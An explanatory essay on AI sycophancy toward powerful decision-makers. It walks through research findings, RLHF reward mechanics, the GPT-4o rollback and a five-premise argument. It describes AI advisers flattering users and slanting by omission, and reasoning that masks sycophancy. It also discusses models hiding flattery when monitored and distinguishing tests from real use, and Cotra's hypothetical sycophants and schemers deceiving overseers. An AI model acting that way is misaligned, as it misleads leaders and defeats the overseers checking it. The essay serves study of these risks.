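# Whether AI that agrees with leaders could cause a catastrophe without any hidden goal

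## The argument and the terms it needs

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. Most concern about it has focused on private users. A model could also be sycophantic towards a leader, meaning a person whose decision can cause very large harm, such as a commander, a minister, a central banker or the head of a large firm.

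Suppose a commander wants to strike a weapons depot near a border town tonight. She gives the intelligence file to an adviser model (a language model consulted on a decision that a human then makes), says she thinks the strike is right, and asks for an assessment. The model replies that her reasoning is sound, citing launchers that may move by morning, clear weather and an earlier strike that drew no reply. Her deputy, who thinks the strike is a mistake, gives the same model the same file and explains why he would wait. It replies that his reasoning is sound too, because the count of civilians is two days old, the enemy has moved reserves forward, and a day's delay would do little harm. Neither answer contains a false sentence, yet both officers go into the meeting more confident in their opposing views.

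Something similar happens with domestic quarrels. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and presented each to four commercial models twice, once from each side. In one, a 15-year-old is angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner; in the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The verdict was "not at fault" both times. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs when accessed through its programming interface, and in 43% through its public website. ChatGPT's rate was 24 points higher on the website. An army's own system would be a third means of access, and neither figure can be assumed to apply to it. The measure is also rough, because the models could only answer "at fault" or "not at fault",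 so clearing both sides could also reflect a consistent judgment that nobody was to blame.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any opening, one word at a time. A model trained only this way is a poor adviser, so developers add preference training, which adjusts the model to give answers that human raters, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Where raters favour answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree as well as to help.

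The model builds each answer from the text it receives, which includes the commander's opinion as well as the intelligence file. Unless someone has set the system up to share stored material, nothing carries over from the deputy's conversation to the commander's. No step in the process compares the two answers.

None of this involves a motive, though the word "sycophant" suggests one. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note that the word historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human agent. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues for dropping the term because models have no advantage to seek. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) keep it as the name for a pattern in outputs, whatever the motive, because researchers can rarely observe intent. That usage suits the question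 here, which is whether harm could occur without scheming. A model schemes when it deceives people to advance a hidden aim that it pursues across situations.

### What counts as sycophancy

Agreement is often correct. If the file favours the strike, the commander should hear that. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test that requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less grounded, balanced or independent. A response can meet all three without containing a factual error.

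The phrase "beyond what the evidence supports" in the definition is hard to apply because a commander's opinion is itself evidence. She may know more about the ground than the file contains. Ye and colleagues describe a method that compares how far the model shifts its judgment with how far a perfectly rational adviser would shift after seeing the same evidence, and treats only the excess as sycophancy. That seems the right idea, but somebody still has to decide how far a commander's opinion should shift a rational adviser's judgment.

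Three forms matter for leaders. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. For example, the first assessment puts a clinic inside the blast radius, the commander replies that she doubts it, and the second assessment drops the clinic. Selective support is offering mostly true points for the user's leaning (the belief or plan she favoured before asking) and leaving out those against it. An assessment might list four good reasons to strike and omit a report that families are sheltering next door. Praise is unearned flattery of the user or her work, as when the assessment includes a compliment on the commander's unusually clear reading of the enemy.

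Researchers have studied open sycophancy much more than the quiet kind. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 deal with models openly contradicting a correct answer to match a user's error, and only 16 with slanting by framing or omission on matters of opinion (a paper can count under both). Yet the 106 experts they surveyed consider the quiet kind about as sycophantic, rating implicit ways of favouring a user's position 1.20 on average and explicit ways 1.13, on a scale from −3 to +3. Individual experts disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count as sycophancy, which the averages don't show.

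### Why selective support is hard to notice

A fact-checker could check every line of the commander's assessment and find nothing false. Ye and colleagues observe that omission leaves no identifiable point of disagreement to catch. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user worries that vaccines are dangerous. The day's true headlines are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A chatbot that can report only true headlines, but picks the one that best fits the user's worry, reports the allergic reaction. The user would have to know about the other headline to see the problem, and a leader consults an adviser because she has not read everything.

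One answer is not enough to tell whether a model is flattering the user. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, put opposite opinions to Llama-3-8B, a small and by now old model. It agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with users who preferred movies, so it favoured books whoever was asking. The first result alone would have looked like flattery. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with users on both sides. The commander never asks the deputy's question, and so cannot tell whether the AI holds a stable opinion or leans towards whoever is asking.

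Researchers can measure the slant directly if they have enough users on each side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on tasks such as dividing up an investment portfolio, then let some of them talk to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. No participant could have worked that out from a single conversation. Some people may even mistake slanted advice for neutral advice. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) summarize earlier experiments on personal conflicts in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased. A sample comment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) praises "helpful guidance free from bias".

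### The five premises

The argument that sycophancy alone could cause a catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Leaders consult models on grave questions and reveal their leaning.
2. The model's answer tilts towards that leaning, and does so for powerful users too.
3. The tilt changes what the leader believes or chooses.
4. Nothing else corrects the error in time.
5. Some of these errors are catastrophic.

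The question is whether AI could cause a catastrophe this way, so each premise only has to hold sometimes, but all of them have to hold in the same decision. Even plenty of evidence that the advice is tilted toward agreement does little to support the argument if the people receiving it choose as they would have anyway.

Procurement records, usage logs and testimony could show whether leaders consult models at all. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) reports that the Dutch army is developing its own version of ChatGPT, called DefGPT, to help operators in wartime. That is a sign of military adoption, but weak evidence that generals or ministers consult models. Evidence that leaders use models only to tidy their prose, or that their staff ask carefully neutral questions, would count against the premise.

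The other half of premise 1, that leaders reveal their leaning, is easier to grant. A commander who asks how to time a strike has already shown that she wants one. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models that are now outdated accepted the asker's framing in 90% of answers to personal questions, against 60% for human advisers. Models appear to agree more when a user argues a case than when she asks about it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), which covered 38 topics, Llama 4 Maverick's sycophancy rate rose from 34.2% when the user asked directly to 94.7% when the user argued. If the system keeps a profile of a leader, she may not have to state her view in the conversation at all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage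 points across 14 models.

The two-officer comparison tests the tilt itself (premise 2) by holding the facts fixed and changing only the user's leaning. If the answers stayed the same whatever the user's leaning, that would refute the premise. There is strong evidence for the tilt on questions with a known answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), when a user simply stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families. Grave decisions seldom have a known answer, so designs like that of *Poli-Bias* (2026) are more relevant. It gives models the same international conflict with a user who is a law student from the aggressor country, the target country or no particular country, and scores whether the analysis moves towards the user's side. Varying the user's rank in the same way would test the clause about powerful users, which requires only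 that the tilt persist when the user has high rank, even if it doesn't grow with rank.

The tilt also has a rival explanation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models frequently shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it is the user's own, and that they side more often with an apparently reliable source than with a user who contradicts it. If this explains most of the tilt, a good intelligence file could outweigh the commander's opinion, and the problem would be worst where the file contains little information.

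Premise 3 can fail even when the tilt is real. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together, on average, with the slanted chatbot than with no chatbot. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened that effect. Flattering advice may therefore do better than no advice but worse than candid advice, so whether the premise holds depends on whether flattering AI is compared with no AI, a candid AI or human advisers. The best support for the premise would be an experiment that recorded what experienced decision-makers favoured, randomly assigned them to different advisers, and found that the flattered ones moved further than the others in the direction they already favoured. No difference, or movement back towards the middle, would count against it.

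The argument assumes premise 4 without testing it, and whether the premise holds depends on institutions. Military lawyers, cabinets, boards and markets all exist partly to catch a leader's mistakes, and how well they do so varies by country and firm. Case histories would be the natural evidence, because they can show whether dissent reached the leader while there was still time to act on it. *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis*, an essay about human flatterers, blames Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine on advisers who told him what he wanted to hear. One commenter objects that figures on profit and market share keep a chief executive in touch with reality, but a leader ordering a strike within the hour would have no such figures to check first.

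The two-officer case poses a problem for premise 4, because the model gave the deputy arguments too. Sycophancy towards everyone strengthens dissenters as well as leaders, so correction fails only under further conditions, such as when the commander can ignore her deputy or the staff all lean the same way before anyone consults the model.

Premise 5 has no direct example on record so far. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists harms linked to sycophantic models under headings such as mental health, financial loss and medical harm, but none concerns a decision by a government or an army. Support for the premise has to come from the kinds of decisions leaders face. Axelrod and Page, writing about human sycophants, single out proposals that usually turn out well but do harm on average, because a small share of the outcomes are catastrophic. Evidence that leaders make model-assisted decisions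 in small, reversible steps would weaken the premise.

### The contrast with automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement or checking. It differs from sycophancy, in which the machine's output follows the person's view. Batista and Griffiths distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model invents false information. Sycophancy instead returns the user's existing belief in a form that looks like new evidence. They note that a user who wonders whether movies are getting longer is likely to get an affirming reply, and so is one who wonders whether they are getting shorter.

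With automation bias, the two officers receive the same verdict and accept it, so they end up agreeing, possibly on a mistake. With sycophancy, they receive opposite verdicts, and each has a new reason to keep their original view. Telling officers to trust their own judgement over the machine's makes sense against automation bias, but it doesn't help the commander, because the machine repeated the commander's own judgement.

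Sycophancy and automation bias can also compound each other. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, gives an example in which an AI system tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians, when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. The answer is sycophantic because it leans towards what the officer hoped for, and the officer shows automation bias if they then skip the check because a computer supplied the answer.

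## Why agreeing with the user needs no hidden goal

A model may agree with the commander simply because agreeable answers scored slightly higher in training than equally good answers that disagreed. Preference training usually has three steps. First, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a numerical score, until its scores predict what people picked. Finally, they adjust the adviser model to produce answers with higher scores, so it learns from predictions of what the raters would have liked rather than from new ratings.

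### A worked example

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In each pair the two are equally good, but one agrees with the user and the other doesn't. The raters pick the agreeable answer 55 times. Under the formula, agreement must then be worth

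r(agree) − r(disagree) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

That gap grows in the third step, when developers train the adviser model towards high scores while penalizing it for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of this process. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two kinds of answer, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of (55/45)^β.

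| Training pressure (β) | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 5 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 88% | 28% |
| 20 | 98% | 74% |

At β = 10, a 55–45 preference among raters becomes an 88–12 split in the model's answers, although no rater had a stronger preference than that original 55–45. The last column shows that well-known facts are safer, because a model that starts out confident that the user is wrong agrees less often at every level of pressure. Even that model, though, agrees about three times in four at β = 20. The commander's question of whether to strike a depot tonight has no settled answer, so it probably belongs nearer the middle column.

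The example assumes the two answers are equally good. If raters could see that the candid answer was better and gave it a full extra point for that, it would easily outscore the agreeable one. The preference for agreement therefore has the most influence when raters can't tell which answer is better, and few raters could judge two competing assessments of an airstrike.

Punishing blatant flattery doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose one agreeable answer in ten is so fawning that raters reject it 99 times in 100, while the other nine keep their small advantage. On average, agreeable answers now score below candid ones, but strong training favours the highest-scoring answers, whatever the average. It removes the fawning answers and keeps the other agreeable ones, so at β = 10 the model still agrees about 87% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a minority of high-scoring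 answers can reverse the effect expected from the average.

### What raters actually prefer

Evidence that raters favour agreement goes back to a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which found sycophancy in five leading assistants of the time across several kinds of writing task. In the human choices used to train such assistants, raters were more likely to pick an answer that matched the user's views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests this is partly because the same score captures both a rater's dislike of a wrong answer and their discomfort at being contradicted.

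More recent measurements support a weaker version of this. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average, while on the rest, the corrections scored at least as high. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the first group of questions and fell on the second. Optimization can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

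The figure of 55 in 100 is realistic for some datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human choices. In one that Anthropic built with paid raters, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives about 55 to 45. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, the same calculation gives about 54 to 46. Raters for the third dataset, who came from five countries, showed almost no preference.

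Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is not a fault. The preference for agreeing with users who were wrong varied by dataset. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in the third collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Higher stakes didn't reliably make raters stricter. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the preference for agreement roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena but shrank by about three quarters in Anthropic's data. Whether an adviser model learned to flatter therefore depends on whose choices its developer trained it on.

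Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when raters judge answers to their own questions, because a person with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, an army that tuned its adviser model on officers' ratings of their own conversations would be choosing a riskier method than having other people rate them.

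### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known sycophancy failure in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

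OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' examples, including praise for a business selling excrement on a stick and support for a user's decision to stop taking medication.

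OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism above. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the terms of the worked example, the update increased the reward for agreement and reduced the weight of the rewards that had outweighed it.

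OpenAI's checks before launch had much the same weakness. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction. A ministry would make the same mistake if it judged its adviser model by how satisfied ministers were with it.

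People outside OpenAI can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, because the company changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The flattery was crude enough for the company to notice within days, but a model that only left out the second-best argument against a strike might have stayed in service.

### Sycophancy that nobody rewarded

Sycophancy can also arise when the training data contain no flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) examines OLMo 3, a model with openly published training data. Its developers skipped the separate reward model and trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the better answer and a small model the worse one. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely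 as the small one to give in when a user objected to a correct answer.

OLMo picked up both traits. Its rate of capitulation rose from 12% to 32% during this stage, although almost nothing in the data resembled capitulation. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and in those both the better and the worse answer did as the user asked. Training only on the pairs from the large and small models gave a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

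This is strong evidence that sycophancy can be a by-product. No rater asked for capitulation, and training did not reward it. The model picked it up, along with other habits, from a more capable model.

Training a model to sound friendly can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies. No step scored replies on whether they agreed with the user. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates averaged 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points.

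Only part of that gap is sycophancy, since most of it was there before the user expressed any belief and only the additional few points depend on the user being wrong. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smaller models, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would miss the change.

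Developers can also tilt a model toward agreement through the instructions they give an automated judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges whose grading rules stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with judges that played those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to cause trouble.

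### Why developers can't simply penalize agreement

If training rewards agreement too much, the obvious remedy is to subtract some of that reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In their worked example, a penalty of 0.20 exactly cancels the excess reward. But the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs to know when that is.

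A penalty on all agreement can make the model disagree too often. In the worked example, if the developer sets the penalty at 0.40, agreement falls from 88% to 12% at β = 10. The model then objects to nearly every plan, including good ones, because the user proposed it, and a commander would soon learn to ignore the objections.

That extreme case is a calculation, and no experiment here has produced such a model, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) shows why the problem is real. The researchers tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the pattern of internal activity associated with agreement, but they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing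 agreement with users who were right, or doing some other damage. Inside these models, the signal that an answer matches what the user said overlaps with signals that help identify good answers.

They found actual overcorrection in a simpler case, answer length. Older reward models gave higher scores to long answers, so developers trained newer ones not to, and several of those now score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

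A more targeted method has had some success. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did not change the training data. Instead, they penalized the model whenever its choice between two answers depended on an internal signal for sycophancy, though the model could still detect when an answer agreed with the user. This reduced sycophancy in models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and preserved their general abilities, where changes to the data or the training objective alone had failed. So the overlap that Fein and colleagues found in finished reward models may not be permanent.

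### What "goal-free" means

None of these mechanisms requires a goal, but a model trained this way could still have acquired one. Here, sycophancy counts as goal-free if the model doesn't adjust its answers to bring about any outcome beyond the answer itself. In that case, the model slants its answer toward the leaning in the user's text, and nothing else about the world controls the slant.

A system with a goal changes its methods when the old ones stop working, as a chess program does when its opponent blocks an attack, whereas a habit continues as long as its trigger is there. Suppose researchers tell an adviser model, through its technical documents, that inspectors will score every answer months later, only on accuracy, and will ignore the commander's reaction. A model that pursues good ratings should then become more candid, while one with a habit of agreeing should agree about as often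 as before. One trial wouldn't show which kind of model it is, since a model might have a habit of responding to the word "accuracy", but a consistent pattern across many different setups would be informative.

A model with a goal is scheming only if it hides that goal and deceives people to advance it, so a model that openly tries to please its user isn't scheming.

A habit of agreeing is enough to make a model flatter both sides of a dispute, as the commander's model did with her and her deputy. This behaviour is poor evidence of a hidden aim concerning the strike, because the two answers support opposite sides. It doesn't count as scheming unless something else explains why the model would gain from making both officers confident.

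A model that "flatters to be used more" is a harder case, because the phrase covers two situations. The developer may have kept whichever version brought users back most often. Usage would then explain the flattery without the model having a goal, just as visits from bees explain a flower's bright colour. Alternatively, the model itself may have the goal of being used more. It might then flatter officers who enjoy flattery and be blunt with those who would otherwise stop consulting it. If it also passed its advice off as impartial to keep people coming back, it would be scheming, even though more usage sounds like a petty aim.

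The third case is a model that hides its flattery when someone is watching. This would often be scheming, but training could also produce it without a hidden goal. If developers penalize flattery only on inputs that look like tests, the model may learn a habit of being candid on those inputs and flattering elsewhere. The behavior is scheming if the model hides its flattery so that its overseers won't correct it. A sign of this would be that the model also hides its flattery from unfamiliar kinds of monitoring, such as a secret audit it learns about from a stray email, and flatters again once it has reason to think the audit has ended.

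A weaker form of concealment already occurs. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that letting models reason before answering generally made their final decisions less sycophantic, but that in some cases the reasoning masked the sycophancy with one-sided arguments, faulty logic or miscalculations. Such reasoning could easily mislead an officer. That alone doesn't make it scheming, because a model trained to give reasons for its answers will also give reasons for a sycophantic one.

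### Whether seeking approval is itself a goal

A serious objection to calling this behavior goal-free is that a model that pleases its user in every conversation, on every subject, might be pursuing approval, which is an outcome. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as pursuing approval in a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and schemers, who have their own plans for the company. All three types can do well in an interview that the child designs.

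Cotra's sycophant is much more dangerous than a chatbot that agrees too often, because it "single-mindedly" and resourcefully pursues human approval. A financial model might put clients into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look excellent. A biotechnology model might secretly release a pathogen so that it can quickly supply the cure. Such models might even tamper with cameras to make results look good. Their goal is still approval, whereas a schemer only pretends to have that goal until it is safe to stop.

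By the definitions used here, a model that released a pathogen to win praise would be scheming, since it would be deceiving people to advance an aim they didn't know about. Cotra draws the line differently, classifying models by their ultimate goals, so an argument about "sycophants" in Cotra's sense doesn't necessarily apply to an adviser model that picks convenient facts.

An AI that consistently agrees with users doesn't necessarily have a goal. Someone who says "sorry" whenever a stranger bumps into them may not be trying to achieve anything. A stable habit of agreeing needs a trigger and a response, but not a preference about how the world should be. Cotra reports a version of this view among optimists about AI, who expect models to act largely out of habit or to have only narrow, short-lived goals. Pessimists expect training on complex tasks to favour long-term goals, because pursuing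 a goal is a simple way to do well at many things.

The habit view seems better supported for adviser models, mainly because OLMo became more sycophantic without any reward for winning users over. The pessimists' argument is stronger for models that carry out long projects and can try one method after another. An adviser model that also runs parts of an operation would be closer to that kind of model.

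*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that partly supports each side. It treats the model as a rational agent that aims to have its answers preferred but is mistaken about what people prefer. The agent assumes that agreement and honesty are opposite ends of a single scale, so if agreeing wins approval 60% of the time, honesty must win it 40% of the time.

Suppose people approve of honest answers 80% of the time and agreeable ones 60%. A model that always agrees gets 60% approval, wrongly estimates that honesty would get 40%, and keeps agreeing, so it never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. A model that starts out honest gets 80% and stays honest. With these numbers, a model that agrees more than 75% of the time drifts towards always agreeing, while one that agrees less often drifts towards honesty. A model with correct estimates would choose honesty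 whenever honesty won more approval. For a model that makes the mistaken estimate above, honesty is the only stable result if people approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeable ones less than half the time.

This supports the objection, because the agent in the theory does want approval. But that desire is an assumption needed for the mathematics, and Xu and colleagues' results don't show that real models have it. The theory also exposes a weakness in the flexibility test. An approval-seeker stuck in this trap would keep agreeing even after candour had become a better way to win approval, so from outside it would seem to be agreeing out of habit. The test works only if the model recognises that the rules have changed.

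The dispute over whether a model agrees out of habit or to win approval matters less for the question of catastrophe than for detection. Even a model that seeks only the commander's approval of its answer has no goal concerning whether the strike goes ahead. The harm would still come from her own leaning towards the strike, strengthened by the advice. Detection could be harder, though, because a capable model that seeks approval might learn to evade tests, while one that agrees out of habit would not try to.

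### Reversing the user's leaning

The two-officer comparison can also help distinguish sycophancy from a hidden agenda. A sycophantic model's advice reverses when the user's leaning does, while advice that serves a hidden aim keeps its direction. If a model secretly favoured war, it would encourage the commander to strike and try to talk her deputy out of waiting.

The training mechanism explains why a sycophantic model's answer reverses when the user's position does. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters are biased towards whatever position the user has taken, so they can favour opposite answers to the same question. A reward model can learn to reward agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue equally.

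The result will often be a matter of degree. Suppose the model rates the case for striking from −10 (certainly wait) to +10 (certainly strike), and gives +6 when the user favours the strike and −4 when the user favours waiting. The average of the two ratings is +1, and the user's view moves the rating 5 points in either direction. Some of that shift may be legitimate, since an officer's opinion is evidence. The +1 might reflect an honest reading of the file, an accidental bias or a hidden aim, and only comparing it with the evidence can help to tell which.

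Two kinds of model could defeat the test. The first pleases people because that serves its aim, like the model that steers towards usage. Its advice would reverse just as it would if the model agreed out of habit, so telling the two apart requires changing what pleasing people achieves. The second is a patient schemer like Cotra's, which behaves well for as long as that keeps its opportunities open. It could flatter everyone on ordinary questions and give the same advice regardless of the user's view only on the question it cared about. A reversal test on movie preferences or restaurant plans would miss it, so the test has to use the decisions that matter, such as the strike itself, and look as much like real use as possible.

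## Whether models agree more with experts and people of high rank

So far the commander and her deputy have been two users with opposite leanings, and their difference in rank has not mattered. Premise 2 requires the tilt to persist when the user is powerful. A model might agree more with a general because generals tend to know more about war, or rank might make no difference. The effect of rank is easier to judge by comparison with how far current models side with an ordinary user.

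### How far current models side with users

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims. They generated 32 prompts for each claim, from sceptical to convinced, and screened out prompts that contained new evidence. Two other AI models then read each prompt and each answer and estimated how probable the writer seemed to think the claim was. The researchers fitted a line to the results for each claim:

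log-odds of the answer = a + b × log-odds of the prompt

Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. The constant a measures how much the model supports the claim regardless of the user's opinion, and b measures how much its answer shifts with that opinion. The published score is 100 times the average b, so a model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0 and one whose answer shifts exactly as much as the user's opinion scores 100.

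Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance when the user is neutral. The percentages in the table are the chances the same model would imply if the user seemed 90% sure the claim is true.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 (51%) | 19 (60%) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 (53%) | 17 (59%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 (54%) | 18 (60%) |
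| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 (58%) | 34 (68%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 (59%) | 65 (81%) |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 (65%) | 70 (82%) |

If the commander is 90% sure that the town is empty and her deputy is 90% sure that it isn't, a model like GLM-5.2 would estimate the chance that it's empty at 65% when she asks and 35% when he asks. Claude Fable 5 would give both of them nearly the same estimate.

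The right-hand column is probably closer to how a headquarters would use a model. In those prompts the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. For example, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which a good assistant ought to question the premise, and every model went along with the premise more than it did in conversation. When a request for a sign included an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number. A model that would dispute the claim that the town is empty if the commander asked about it might therefore leave that claim in a draft order.

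The ranking is more reliable than the size of the scores. Every model's score under instructions was 6 to 34 points higher with GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge than with Gemini 3 Flash as the only judge. The test also covers only single exchanges in English, and a model that never changed its answers in response to what people told it would score well. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have all come out since these tests.

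Anthropic also reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight increase in "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging or moralizing. Its assessment also found that the model's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects of this on behaviour, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a model that is candid in tests will be candid in a command post.

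### Claimed expertise and cited experts

A leader usually speaks to a model in the first person, so the most direct evidence comes from users who describe themselves. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, agreement with users' wrong opinions averaged 63.7% and ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. The average overstates sycophancy, because a model guessing at random among the four options in each exam question would match the user's wrong answer 25% of the time. In some versions of the questions, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert, with lines such as "I am a professor in computer science". These claims changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4% in any model. Inside the two models the researchers examined, the activity largely overlapped whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor.

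That looks like a clear negative result, but Kumar and Chopra (2026) found in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that status can matter a great deal when it belongs to someone other than the user. They asked eight newer models trivia questions and included a wrong answer with each. In one version, a note attributed the answer to "the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of it. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the rate of wrong answers in five of the models.

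| Model | Verified source | Self-declared expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Of the answers that a model had got right without any note, the verified source flipped between 45% and 88% in seven of the eight models, and 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user had nearly as much influence as the source in Qwen3.5, and about as much in the older OLMo 2. The researchers also varied the wording of the note in the five models whose weights are public. A hedged suggestion always flipped the fewest answers and a verified source the most.

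The comparison shows that models often give a self-declared expert less weight than a source. It can't show whether they give the expert more weight than an ordinary user, because every user in it claimed to be an expert. The wording also differs, since "verified" implies that someone has checked, while "pretty sure" is a hedge.

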